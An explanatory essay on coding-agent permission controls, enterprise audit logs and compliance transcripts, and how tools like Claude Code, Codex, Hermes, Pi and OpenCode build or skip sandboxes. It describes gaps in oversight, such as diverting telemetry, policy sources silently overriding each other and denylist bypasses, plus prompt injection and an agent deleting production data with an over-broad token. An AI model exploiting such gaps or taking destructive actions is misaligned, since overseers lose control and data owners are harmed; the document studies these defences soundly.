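In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests. The paper argues that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. An explicit request to remember an answer is better evidence of what the user wants, but the user may still not foresee everything that answer will permit.

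In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also allows the agent to retry it outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer might add the rule to save a few clicks without realising that it also removes a check on leaving the sandbox. Users can write a second rule that brings back the prompt for these retries, but they have to know about the problem first.

### Duplicates, closed issues and loud users

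Vendors often close duplicate issues so that engineers can follow one discussion. This makes votes harder to interpret. If 40 people vote for one request and 30 vote for another version of it, closing the second leaves one open issue with 40 votes, although as many as 70 people may want the change.

Vote totals also depend on how people find an issue. In *Windows Codex*, someone posted a problem on OpenAI's forum, and another person replied that the official place for it was the GitHub tracker. The person replying had asked ChatGPT to find the closest existing issue and suggested adding a thumbs-up there if it matched. This advice is helpful, but it can bring in votes from people whose problems are only roughly similar.

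A vendor may close an issue because it has fixed the problem, refused the request or can't reproduce the fault. Many software projects also close issues automatically after a period of inactivity, which favours people who keep posting over people who ask once and wait. Zhang and colleagues chose closed issues because they expected them to include enough discussion or a confirmed fault, but automatic closure provides neither.

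A few users can also sound like many. In *Request for official clarification on Windows sandbox support*, a user of Google's Antigravity wrote that "many Windows users" were seeing an error because its sandbox didn't support Windows. The user assumed that many had already complained through the product's built-in reporting form, which may be true, but only Google can see those reports. By contrast, OpenAI's public call for Windows testers drew just four comments and two replies, though far more people must have wanted the sandbox.

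Issue trackers are especially bad at recording support for safeguards that already exist. The 22.4% of survey participants who wanted an agent to ask for approval every time had no reason to file an issue while their tool did so. Such users show up in trackers only when a vendor removes the prompts, as Cursor did when its sandbox began running commands that users had deliberately left off their allowlists.

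## Audit logs and central controls for companies

Most requests in public trackers come from people who use an agent tool. The people who decide whether a company may use one are often security managers, lawyers and auditors, who have little reason to file issues on GitHub. A developer working alone can choose how much risk to take with a laptop, but a bank with 500 developers is responsible for what all their agents do. OpenAI and Anthropic have built several features for companies like this and describe in detail how they work, but they have published much less about who asked for them.

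### What a company needs before it allows an agent

A company needs to know who is using the tool and to cut off people who leave. Large employers usually want a supplier's accounts to match their own staff directory through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts automatically. They also need rules that employees can't loosen, such as a ban on skipping permission prompts.

Security staff want to export audit logs to a SIEM, the system where they already search other programs' logs. The company has to decide how long to keep the logs, since old ones help with an investigation that starts late but can also leak. The finance department will want spending limits, because an agent keeps making paid model calls for as long as it works.

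Anthropic introduced several of these controls together on 20 August 2025, in *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*. They included managed settings, spending limits for organisations and individual users, and a Compliance API, which lets a company's own programs fetch records of how its staff use Claude. In the same announcement, Anthropic began letting business customers buy Claude Code as part of their subscriptions, and the controls were evidently part of that offer.

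### One command, from the screen to the log

Consider again the developer who types "clean up old branches". Suppose the company collects Claude Code's telemetry, the developer has signed in with a work account, and Claude Code is in Manual mode. Anthropic documents what reaches the company's log at each step:

1. When the developer submits the request, Claude Code sends a `user_prompt` event. It contains the length of the request and a `prompt.id`, which also appears on the events that follow from it.
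2. Claude proposes a command that deletes a branch on the shared server, and the developer clicks "Yes". Claude Code sends a `tool_decision` event with the tool's name (`Bash`), the decision (`accept`) and its source (`user_temporary`, which here means a one-time approval).
3. The command runs, and Claude Code sends a `tool_result` event with its success or failure, its duration and the size of its output.

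All three events carry the time, the session and the developer's email address. With the default settings, an investigator can therefore see that this developer approved a shell command at 14:02 and that it succeeded. The log contains neither the command nor the name of the branch. An administrator can add these and other details, but some information is missing whatever the settings:

| Question | Default log | With extra settings |
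|---|---|---|
| Who was using the tool? | Email address, for people signed in with a Claude account | Names that the company attaches itself, for everyone else |
| What did they ask for? | Length of the request | Full text |
| What ran? | A shell command | The command itself |
| Who or what approved it? | The user, a hook or "config" | The same |
| Which permission rule decided? | Missing | Missing |
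| What did the command print? | Size of the output | Text, through a tracing feature still in beta |
| Which computer was it? | Missing | A name that the company sets on each machine |

Leaving out the rule matters because many problems with agent tools begin with a rule that is too broad. "Config" can mean the company's policy, the developer's own allowlist, the project's settings or the current permission mode. If auto mode's reviewing model made the decision, newer versions record it in a separate field. But if an allowlist rule allowed the deletion, the company can't tell from the event whose rule it was. VS Code does show its user which rule approved a command.

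Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 of Claude Code could produce a `safety_event`, which recorded the settings source of the rule involved and any built-in safety check. Anthropic removed the event in version 2.1.312 and now directs administrators to `tool_decision`, which it acknowledges doesn't always show which check refused a call. The guide doesn't explain the removal.

Logs are least useful for identifying employees at companies that use Claude Code with a plain API key or buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Each logged event identifies only the installation and the session, unless the company adds employees' names. A bank that chose its cloud provider partly for compliance could therefore start with a less useful log than a small firm with ordinary Claude accounts.

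Anthropic has also had to stop developers from diverting the log. Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, developers could send one type of telemetry to a different address even when their company had chosen the destination. Claude Code now removes developers' destination settings when they conflict with the company's. Developers can still turn off a type of telemetry unless the administrator locks that setting too.

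Codex records similar steps. According to OpenAI, its telemetry is off by default and hides the text of prompts, but includes a snippet of each tool's output. If a company runs Codex CLI with network access turned off in the sandbox, the telemetry can't reach the company's collector until an administrator allows that address.

### Transcripts that the vendor keeps

The Compliance API's transcripts come from Anthropic's servers, so they are harder for an employee to tamper with than telemetry, which comes from the developer's machine. At first the API didn't cover Claude Code sessions on developers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates their addition to 11 August 2026.

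Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records the conversation as requests reach its servers, without installing anything on the device. For the branch deletion, a compliance officer could read the developer's request, Claude's reply, the proposed command and any text it returned. They wouldn't see the system prompt, Claude's private reasoning or any images. By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of output to 10,000 bytes, though the officer can request up to about a megabyte.

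These transcripts show Claude's requests and the results it received, which may differ from what happened on the machine. If a command starts a setup script that deletes a folder, the deletion appears only if the script prints something about it. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* advises companies to combine the Compliance API with telemetry and with device and network logs. Hyrax objects that activity records can't confirm whether somebody had properly granted the agent its access. In a case like PocketOS, a transcript could show an agent using a powerful token without showing whether anyone meant the agent to have one.

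Anthropic stores the captured sessions for six years by default, or for a period the customer sets. The maximum is 30 days for organisations with its HIPAA configuration. Without the Compliance API, Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days, so turning it on can greatly extend how long conversations are stored. The transcripts show any passwords and personal data unmasked, so a company that collects transcripts for safety also has a large amount of sensitive data to protect.

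Some companies instead focus on keeping data off the vendor's servers. Enterprise customers can arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing after a request is complete. The Compliance API then has no transcript to return, so the company has to rely on its own telemetry. Sessions that use an API key or an outside cloud provider are also missing from the Compliance API.

A company also has to turn on the Compliance API before it needs the transcripts. Anthropic tells administrators that it captures sessions on employees' machines only while the API is on, so a company that turns it on after an accident won't be able to retrieve the session that caused it.

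OpenAI's equivalent exports the prompts sent to Codex, its responses, the user, the time and the model, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. It is less clear whether the export covers Codex on a developer's own machine. The security company PromptArmor quotes OpenAI as saying that "Usage in local environments is not available". But in May 2026, when describing settings for the desktop app, command-line tool and editor extension, OpenAI wrote that it gets its own Codex activity into its compliance logs by requiring employees to sign in to the company workspace. PromptArmor may be quoting an older limitation. A buyer could check by running a local test session and looking for it in the export.

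### What each plan includes

Vendors reserve some of these features for more expensive plans:

| Feature | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from a file or device-management software | Works with any model provider | Available through a system file or macOS device management |
| Rules from the vendor's web console | Team and Enterprise | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise |
| Telemetry export | Works with any model provider, off by default | Off by default |
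| Compliance interface | Enterprise; Claude Code sessions since August 2026, in beta | Enterprise and Edu; Codex usage logs since December 2025 |
| Audit log | Enterprise | Enterprise, as of April 2026 |
| Spending limits | Team and Enterprise, since August 2025 | Enterprise, as of April 2026 |

The details on Codex's audit log and spending limits come from *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (2026), an independent guide. It also lists single sign-on under the cheaper Business plan but SCIM under Enterprise, and notes that OpenAI doesn't publicly document how administrators set budgets for individual teams.

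GitHub Copilot has also had central controls over automatic approval in VS Code since September 2025, and Cursor has had them over internet addresses since February 2026. Amp, a smaller rival, offers central settings only to Enterprise customers, according to its *Enterprise Managed Settings*.

If a feature is available only on company plans, that is good evidence that it is meant for companies, but weaker evidence that companies asked for it. A vendor may reserve a feature for companies simply because they will pay more for it. Some of the restrictions also have a practical reason, since the vendor runs the service for compliance interfaces and web consoles, whereas telemetry and settings files use the customer's own equipment.

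Smaller customers want audit logs too. codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* explains how to assemble a substitute from several other logs. Its example is the Japanese company ZOZO, which used device-management software to put Claude Code's managed settings on every employee's machine and sent the telemetry to its own database. The considerable work ZOZO did to get the log is better evidence of demand than a plan table, but it doesn't show that Anthropic built either feature in response.

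### Claude Code's managed settings

In August 2025, Anthropic announced managed settings that let administrators control which tools Claude Code could use, which files it could open and which external tool servers it could connect to. A company could deliver the settings as a file or through device-management software, and Anthropic later added delivery from its own web console. *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, a copy of Anthropic's early guide, describes the console as an option for organisations that have no device-management software or whose employees use machines the company doesn't control. Anthropic gave this reason without naming a customer who had the problem.

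When a company can deliver policies in several ways, one policy can accidentally disable another. Suppose a security team puts a file on every laptop that stops Claude Code from reading certain folders. Months later, a colleague uses the web console to choose a default model for everyone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default takes its policy from the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings in the others. The console outranks the file, so the ban on those folders stops working without warning. An administrator can run `/status` on a laptop to see which source Claude Code skipped. Since version 2.1.242, a company can choose to combine the sources instead.

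Under a managed policy, developers can still add commands to an allowlist unless the administrator turns on the setting that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's rules. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy file. The policy applies only to Claude Code, so an employee can avoid it by calling the model from another program.

Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles administrators' mistakes. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox settings could make Claude Code discard nearly all of them, so a typo could remove a company's sandbox rules from every machine at once. Claude Code now checks each value separately and usually treats an invalid one as the strictest choice. The fail-if-unavailable setting is an exception, because otherwise a typo could stop every developer in the company from starting Claude Code. A company whose policy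 had failed this way may have reported the problem, or an Anthropic engineer may have found it, but the guide contains no evidence for either.

By late October 2026, companies could also run the Claude apps gateway, a server that sits between their developers and the model provider. It takes employees' names and groups from the company's login system and adds them to the telemetry. This gives companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider the identity information their telemetry had lacked, though Anthropic doesn't say that those customers prompted it.

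Anthropic changed the gateway and related controls several times over the next two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October | Administrators can apply every policy that matches a developer, where previously only the first one took effect |
| 31 October | Members of a group can share a monthly budget, in addition to their individual limits |
| 3 November | The gateway reports past spending by developer, day or group |
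| 3 November | Telemetry adds the customer's plan, seat type and model provider, and whether Claude Code uses a custom server address |
| 6 November | Administrators can decide which shared budget pays first for a developer in several groups |

With layered policies, a company can write one set of rules for everyone and a stricter set for the payments team, without copying the common rules into both. The November budget option handles employees who belong to two groups, a case that is easy to overlook until it occurs. Customers may well have run into this case during the six days after shared budgets appeared, or Anthropic may have planned both changes together. The changelog gives no reason for the option, so only the timing suggests that customers prompted it.

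On 31 October Anthropic also gave administrators more control over developers' machines. Until then, some changes made in the web console, such as a new hook, took effect only after the developer accepted them. For people signed in on Team and Enterprise plans, settings from Anthropic's servers now apply without that prompt, and Claude Code won't use a stored copy that it can't verify. Hooks run on the employee's own computer, so the old prompt gave employees a choice about what ran there, but it also made a company's policy depend on each employee accepting it.

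### Codex's requirements

OpenAI's Codex lets companies set requirements, which employees can't override, and managed defaults, which employees can change during a session. According to *Managed configuration*, requirements can limit which sandbox modes and approval policies employees may choose, forbid particular commands, and block access to particular files.

A company can deliver requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, macOS device-management software or a system file. Codex combines the requirements from these sources setting by setting. In the earlier example, the laptop file's ban on reading certain folders would still apply if a colleague chose a default model in the console, because the two policies concern different settings. In the cloud service, however, if an employee belongs to two groups with different requirements, Codex applies only those of the first matching group.

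The managed defaults file is apparently the older of the two systems, because Codex still treats two of the file's settings as requirements "for backwards compatibility". Code changes from March 2026 show OpenAI moving more control into the requirements. On 4 March, Bolin's *config* made Codex enforce companies' choices about which features employees could use. Eleven days later, charley-oai (2026) proposed moving the instructions for Codex's automatic reviewer into the requirements as well. Companies can now tell the reviewer which of their servers to trust and which uploads to treat as dangerous.

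The March proposal replaced an earlier plan to distribute those instructions through device-management software. The engineer justified the change by saying that the new route allowed faster policy updates while keeping a default set of instructions in Codex itself. That reason doesn't show whether a customer had wanted its own instructions for the reviewer.

Codex applies the cloud requirements only on a "best-effort" basis. If it can't fetch them and has no valid copy on the machine, it continues without them. This lets developers keep working during an outage, but some of them may have no cloud policy during that time. Companies can instead set Claude Code to refuse to start when it can't fetch the latest policy. Codex customers who need certainty can also put the most important limits in the local file.

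Some requirements also protect less on Windows. On native Windows, a company's ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's own file tools but, according to the documentation, not to shell commands. An administrator who writes one policy for laptops with different operating systems may not realise that its effects vary between them.

### How OpenAI runs Codex on its own staff

In May 2026 OpenAI described the settings it uses for its own employees. Employees can use the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, but not full access. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example blocks Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and limits web searches to OpenAI's cached index. Automatic review handles requests to leave the sandbox.

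Employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, and Codex keeps their credentials in the operating system's secure storage. OpenAI distributes the rules through its cloud service, macOS device management and local files, so it can test different configurations on different teams.

OpenAI uses the logs mainly to explain alerts. Ordinary security software can report that Codex started a program or changed a file, but not why. When such an alert arrives, an AI triage agent reads the employee's original request, the approval decisions, the tool results and any blocked network traffic. It then assesses for the security team whether the action was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs investigation. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network limits interrupt people and where to adjust those limits.

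In its published configuration, OpenAI records the full text of employees' prompts. It advises customers to keep this setting off unless their policy explicitly permits it, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data. OpenAI's own policy presumably permits it, but a customer who copies the example without reading that advice will start collecting everything its developers type to Codex.

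This makes OpenAI, in practice, one of Codex's corporate customers. Its security team uses the same kinds of controls that the company sells, and its employees have the usual reasons to avoid them. Some of what OpenAI learns this way clearly reaches the product. For example, it justified automatic review partly by citing the overly broad rules it found in its internal traffic.

In the March code change, the engineer listed the delivery methods that OpenAI had decided against, including Jamf, a program that companies use to manage Macs, and Statsig, a service for switching software features on and off. A vendor can't normally use Jamf to configure its customers' laptops, so the earlier plan may have been for OpenAI's own laptops. But OpenAI could also have planned to give customers a configuration to distribute themselves.

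There is less evidence that OpenAI was the first customer, or that its own needs led to the audit log. OpenAI published its account after most of the controls existed, and ended it by recommending them to other companies. Its security team can also ask colleagues to build a missing control, while a bank's team has to persuade a supplier or choose another one. Internal use is therefore a good explanation for how OpenAI refined the controls, but a weaker one for why it built them.

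### Evidence of pressure from buyers

The clearest public evidence predates Codex CLI and concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (July 2024) introduced a compliance interface to help customers in finance, healthcare, law and government "comply with logging and audit requirements". It cited FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as well as HIPAA and the European data-protection law GDPR. OpenAI also announced integrations with eight compliance software suppliers and said support for SCIM would follow the next week.

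The announcement named the Spanish bank BBVA, the drug company Moderna, Los Alamos National Laboratory and several other customers as organisations that had worked with OpenAI to introduce AI securely, but it didn't attribute the compliance interface to any of them. The stated reason shows that legal duties in these industries shaped the product, but we don't know which customer, if any, asked for it.

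On 11 December 2025, OpenAI added Codex usage logs to the same compliance interface, which it had designed for an office chatbot 17 months earlier. This weakens any explanation that attributes the logs to accidents with coding agents. A company that already exports its employees' chats for auditors will want to export their coding sessions too, and the vendor has much less to build.

Anthropic followed a similar path. In August 2025, it announced that the Compliance API would help organisations "better meet regulatory requirements". The announcement quoted two customers, the supply-chain company Altana and Behavox, which both praised Claude Code's coding help and mentioned neither logs nor regulations. This was true even though Behavox sells compliance and security software and would be a natural customer to ask for audit logs. Being named as a customer in an announcement doesn't show that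 a company influenced the product.

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for adding Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains that security and compliance teams already relied on the API for audits and legal searches, but that it didn't include their coding sessions. This is good evidence that corporate needs caused the extension, because it identifies a type of customer and what that customer lacked. However, Anthropic was also selling the service, so it had a strong incentive to describe it as something its customers needed.

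Health-privacy law has affected the settings more visibly. Anthropic starts organisations that use its HIPAA configuration in Manual mode, stores their sessions for less time, and gives them an example policy with a sandbox, a list of permitted network addresses and extra protection for credentials. These choices apply to one legal category of customer, so the law explains them much better than general concern about safety does. It is not public whether hospitals negotiated the details or Anthropic's lawyers worked them out.

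OpenAI's 2024 announcement also listed SOC 2 Type 2, an independent report on a supplier's security controls. Corporate buyers often request this report, and it can help a supplier pass their security reviews. OpenAI listed it as a general feature of ChatGPT Enterprise, so the listing doesn't connect it to any particular control in Codex.

The similarities between tools don't settle the question either. Barbaste and colleagues found that layers of corporate control and support for device management were appearing across agent tools in the first half of 2026. Large buyers often evaluate several suppliers with the same list of requirements, which would lead those suppliers to add similar features. Vendors also read each other's documentation. Amp's policy file has the same name as Claude Code's, `managed-settings.json`, and is in the equivalent system folder on a Mac, which looks more like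 copying than like two companies responding to the same customer. But Amp may have copied the file because a customer who already used Claude Code asked for something similar.

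## What open-source tools copy and what they decline to build

Amp's settings file has the same name as Claude Code's, which suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Open-source tools can provide better evidence, because anyone can read their code, and programmers sometimes credit the source of an idea in comments. The developers of several popular tools chose not to build sandboxes or permission prompts, and some have published their reasons.

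### Eleven tools compared by their code

Most of the evidence about copying comes from the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues, published in July 2026. They chose eleven tools that differed in design, maturity and market position. Four come from companies that make their own models: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are the open-source projects OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other tools, so the researchers included it mainly as a contrast.

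The researchers had published an earlier edition in April, covering eight of the eleven tools. They compared their saved copies of the code with the July versions. In those three months, read-only planning modes spread from two to all four of the model companies' tools. In April they had regarded hooks as distinctive to Claude Code, but by July nine of the eleven tools had them.

The study's weakest evidence concerns Claude Code, because the researchers had only the snapshot that circulated in March. That snapshot was still the newest source available in July, so the three-month comparison can show code changes in only seven tools. The researchers also read the code without running the tools, so they can't tell how well any safeguard works. They inferred the engineers' motives from code and documents, without interviewing them. They substantially revised three of their April conclusions,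 including one about which projects build sandboxes.

### Copying that leaves a record

Hooks are the clearest case of copying between large vendors. Codex has nine hook events whose names match Claude Code's almost word for word, including `PreToolUse`, `UserPromptSubmit` and `SubagentStop`, plus one of its own. Two teams could easily both think of running a script before each command, but they would be unlikely to choose the same set of names. Mistral Vibe's equivalent of `PreToolUse` is `before_tool`, and Pi's is `tool_call`.

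Codex can also import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate the settings, so OpenAI's engineers must have studied how Claude Code stores both. The importer suggests that OpenAI kept the hook names the same so that companies with existing Claude Code hooks could switch to Codex more easily.

Anthropic credited a user discussion in Claude Code's tracker when it released hooks in June 2025. Codex copied the feature, so its users got it whether or not they had asked for it.

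The evidence for Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, is more direct. Comments in its code credit Codex for automatic approval and OpenCode for the way it finds the text to change in a file. Nous Research also called automatic approval "Codex-inspired" in the release notes for the version that introduced it, *Hermes Agent v0.3.0 (v2026.3.17)* (2026), and gave the number of the code change. This evidence is unusually good because the company acknowledged the copying at the time.

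Nous Research seems to have copied the idea and part of the name, since OpenAI called its feature Smart Approvals and Hermes has "smart approvals". It can't have copied the code directly, because Codex is written in Rust and Hermes in Python. The designs also differ. Codex's reviewer receives a condensed transcript and returns a structured verdict, while the July version of Hermes limited its reviewing model's answer to 16 tokens, or a few words.

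Hermes can also import a user's setup from Claude Code or Codex, including allowlists, according to Nous Research. This saves work, but it may bring in rules that were too broad in the old tool. A rule may also allow more commands in Hermes than it did in the old tool, because tools match commands differently.

### Cortex Code's familiar sandbox

Similarity is much weaker evidence when nobody acknowledges a source. Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, has an agent tool called Cortex Code. Its sandbox settings, described in Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, closely resemble Claude Code's:

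| | Claude Code | Cortex Code |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the sandbox on | `/sandbox`, off by default | `/sandbox`, off by default |
| Modes | Run sandboxed commands without asking, or keep the prompts | The same two |
| Isolation on Mac and Linux | Seatbelt and Bubblewrap | Seatbelt and Bubblewrap |
| Default file access | Read almost everything, write mainly in the project | The same |
| If a command can't run in the sandbox | The agent can ask to run it outside | The same |
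| Websites, if the user has set no list | Asks about each new one | Allows all |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Windows' own restricted permissions |

Few tools suit this job on a Mac or Linux, which explains some of the similarity. Codex also uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. But coincidence is unlikely to explain why the command, the two modes and the way out of the sandbox are all the same.

Snowflake may have imitated Claude Code's settings, or it may have built on the sandbox component that Anthropic released as open source in October 2025 and encouraged other companies to use in their own agents. Snowflake's guide doesn't mention Anthropic or the component. The similarity makes some connection likely but doesn't show what it was.

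The difference in website access matters more for safety than all the similarities. With Snowflake's defaults, a sandboxed command can read private keys and send them to any site, the combination Anthropic warned about. In Cortex Code's default mode the user has to approve each command, so the risk is most serious for people who switch to automatic approval. Snowflake calls the sandbox experimental and may change these defaults.

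### The order in which automatic review appeared

Automatic review appeared in four tools within eleven weeks in spring 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Documented link to another tool |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | OpenAI adds a reviewing model to Codex's public code | None |
| 17 March | Nous Research releases smart approvals in Hermes | Yes, to Codex |
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode in Claude Code | None |
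| Second half of April | OpenAI releases its reviewer under the name Auto-review | None |
| 29 May | Cursor releases its own Auto-review | None |

*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the first date, and OpenAI's release notes for version 0.115.0 confirm that it included the reviewer.

Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex's reviewer as an example of Codex converging on Claude Code's design. In April they had written that Codex had no reviewer model, perhaps because their copy of the code was older or because users had to switch the feature on. But OpenAI's code was public 11 days before Anthropic launched auto mode, so OpenAI can't have copied the launch, and Anthropic couldn't have built and tested auto mode in that time. The two companies probably worked on the idea separately, since both were trying to reduce approval fatigue, though either may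 have heard about the other's plans.

Nous Research released its version four days after OpenAI added the code. It could move that quickly because OpenAI develops Codex in public, where rivals can read the code for a new feature before most users have tried it.

The evidence that Cursor copied other reviewers is the timing and a shared name. Its engineers surely knew about those reviewers by late May, and Cursor chose the name "auto-review" a month after OpenAI had used it. But the name is an obvious one, and Cursor's own explanation mentions tired users and blocked actions, not rivals.

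Automatic review later became the default in two of these tools. Anthropic began making the change in August. Barbaste and colleagues described Hermes's reviewer as optional in July, and by November Nous Research had made it the default. Nous Research may have followed Anthropic's example, but only the timing suggests it.

### Pi's case against a partial sandbox

Pi, a deliberately small tool by the programmer Mario Zechner, gives the model four tools by default and leaves most other features to extensions. It runs commands with the user's permissions and doesn't ask first.

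Pi's developers argue, in security documentation quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Someone who trusted such a sandbox might give the agent access to files they would otherwise have withheld. This worry is reasonable, because users relied on Cursor's denylist until researchers showed how easily commands could bypass it.

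The argument works best against checks that run inside the agent's own program. It is weaker against a sandbox like Codex's, where the operating system enforces the limits. Pi's safety guide recommends that kind of isolation, and describes running all of Pi in a container, virtual machine or sandbox as usually the strongest practical option. Pi's developers and OpenAI therefore agree that isolation protects a machine, but OpenAI builds it into Codex while Pi's developers leave it to the user. The drawback is that someone who installs Pi and never reads the guide has no isolation.

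Pi does have one prompt of its own, where users say whether they trust a project before Pi loads most of the project's settings and extensions. By default, Pi loads instruction files such as AGENTS.md whatever the user answers, so hostile text in them can still reach the model. The developers say the user's answer doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards.

Developers of open-source tools sometimes add features they had declined to build. In July, Pi's developers rejected MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to external tool servers. By October, Pi could load MCP servers, but its developers still hadn't added a sandbox or routine approval prompts.

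### How closely OpenCode reads a command

In July, OpenCode had about 184,000 GitHub stars, more than any other dedicated coding agent. It has no sandbox either, but its developers have put much more work into permissions. By default, the agent can do most things inside the project, but it asks for approval before it accesses files outside it, reads a `.env` file (where developers often keep passwords), or makes the same tool call three times in a row.

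When a user wants to approve commands individually, OpenCode works out the structure of each one with a parser, the kind of program that reads code according to its grammar. Suppose the agent wants to run `git commit` and the user chooses "always allow":

1. OpenCode identifies the program, `git`, and the words that follow it.
2. It looks in a list of about 130 entries to see how many words identify the action. For `git` the answer is two.
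3. It saves a rule that allows `git commit` with any further options, but not `git push`.

A Cursor user wanted this distinction in August 2026, when Cursor's settings window only let users allow or refuse `git` as a whole. OpenCode's developers had a language model write the list, so it may contain mistakes that would make saved rules too broad or too narrow. The parser also picks out file paths in commands that move or delete files, and OpenCode prompts the user if a path leads outside the project. But the parser can't determine what a script will do once it starts.

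OpenCode also saves the state of the project in a separate, hidden Git repository as the agent works, so the user can undo file changes and go back to an earlier point in the conversation. These snapshots could have restored some of the work that users of other tools lost, as long as the files were in the project.

OpenCode's security policy, *Security*, describes the permission system as a user experience (UX) feature "to help users stay aware" of what the agent does. The developers say they didn't design it to isolate anything, and tell people who need isolation to use Docker. They also write that OpenCode asks before running commands and writing files, but Barbaste and colleagues found a permissive default. The two descriptions may concern different versions, but someone who read only the policy could expect many more prompts than they would get.

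The policy also rules out vulnerability reports about escaping a sandbox, according to a forum answer by Claude Opus 4.5 in *Does opencode support sandboxing?*. Pi's developers likewise treat prompt injection and the missing sandbox as generally out of scope. These exclusions are fair, since nobody can break a boundary that doesn't exist. But developers who decline to build a boundary also lose much of the outside help that might have improved it. Vulnerability reports led to many of the improvements in Gemini CLI, Copilot and Amazon Q, while a researcher who shows that OpenCode's agent can leave the project folder hasn't found anything the developers promised to prevent.

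### The commands Hermes never runs

Hermes is a coding tool and a personal assistant that people can message through services such as Telegram and Slack. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) assumes a single trusted user and aims to protect that person from the model's mistakes. Commands run directly on the user's machine by default, but the user can run them elsewhere, such as in a Docker container, on another computer or with a cloud service.

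On the user's own machine, Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If a command matches, the reviewing model approves it, refuses it or passes it to the user. Hermes skips these checks in a container. Nous Research's *Security* explains that the container is the boundary and that a destructive command inside it can't harm the host machine.

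That is true of the host machine but not of everything the agent can reach. `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, is on the list of dangerous patterns, but an agent working in a container with a database password could send that command to a live database elsewhere without any check. The PocketOS deletion was similar in that the data was on another company's servers. Barbaste and colleagues found in July that Hermes made one exception, restoring the checks if the user had connected a folder on the host machine to the container. Users can also write rules against particular commands, and these apply in containers too.

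Hermes also has a short list of commands that it refuses in every mode, such as wiping the whole file system or formatting the disk the computer is running from. Neither turning off all prompts nor clicking "always allow" overrides the list. In the July version, Hermes checked only at startup whether prompts were turned off, so that hostile text couldn't make the agent turn them off partway through a task.

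Like Claude Code's rule protecting the home directory, this list barely inconveniences users, but it still works by matching text. Nous Research concedes that the similar rules users write themselves can't follow every script or renamed program, and recommends an isolated environment for real containment.

Nous Research has kept adding checks of this kind. Its *Security* (2026) listed five layers of protection in March, and by November there were eight. One newer layer stops the agent's file-editing functions from changing SSH keys and other credentials, though a shell command can still change them.

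Hermes, from Nous Research, can also reduce repeated prompts by searching a user's past approvals and suggesting additions to the allowlist. It adds only the ones the user picks. It never suggests the most destructive commands, even if the user has approved deleting the same folder a hundred times, so approval fatigue doesn't lead the feature to suggest permanent permission for them.

### Aider and OpenHands

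Aider, one of the earliest agent tools, has no sandbox and no automatic risk assessment. It can ask the user to confirm actions, and it checks edited Python code for errors, which catches faulty code but not harmful commands.

Aider's developers don't seem to have argued against newer safeguards. By July 2026 volunteers were mostly just maintaining the tool. Its last stable release had come out in February, and it received only 18 code changes between the two editions of the study. Its lack of a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected the idea. Pi is a better example of a refusal because its developers were active and gave a reason.

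OpenHands can both isolate the agent's work and check its actions for risk. It can run the work in Docker, in Apptainer (a container program common on research computers) or on a remote machine. Before an action runs, several checks can each rate its risk as low, medium or high. In one, the agent rates its own action. Another sends the action to a service from the security company Gray Swan. Two more apply fixed rules, for example against downloading code and running it immediately.

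OpenHands then uses the highest risk rating. If hostile text persuades the agent to rate a dangerous download as low risk but a fixed rule rates it as high, OpenHands treats the download as high risk. With the setting that confirms only risky actions, it then asks the user. OpenHands also counts a check that breaks down as a high rating.

This is a sensible way to use an unreliable check, because a bad answer from the agent can't cancel a warning from a rule. But a single overcautious check can cause a prompt every time, and too many prompts bring back approval fatigue. Barbaste and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

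### Do larger projects build sandboxes?

In their April edition, Barbaste and colleagues noticed that the two largest tools, Codex and Gemini CLI, were the two with their own sandboxes for Mac, Linux and Windows. They took this as a sign that larger tools were more likely to have their own sandboxes. This was plausible, since a good sandbox takes thousands of lines of code and a lot of testing.

Two of the three tools they added in July, Hermes and OpenCode, contradicted it:

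| Tool | Approximate lines of code, July 2026 | Isolation supplied with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.12 million | Own sandbox on three operating systems |
| Hermes | 642,000 | None on the user's machine; containers optional |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | None |
| OpenHands | 80,000–110,000 | Containers and remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 5,000 | Optional containers or Bubblewrap |

Hermes is larger than Codex was in April, when Codex had 621,000 lines of code and already included its sandbox. Mini-SWE-Agent is tiny, but it lets users choose between several kinds of isolation because it relies on programs that other people wrote.

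Line counts are a crude measure. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and other client software, and the researchers warn against precise comparisons of line counts across programming languages. But better counts still wouldn't support the original claim, because both of the large tools without a sandbox are far bigger than OpenHands.

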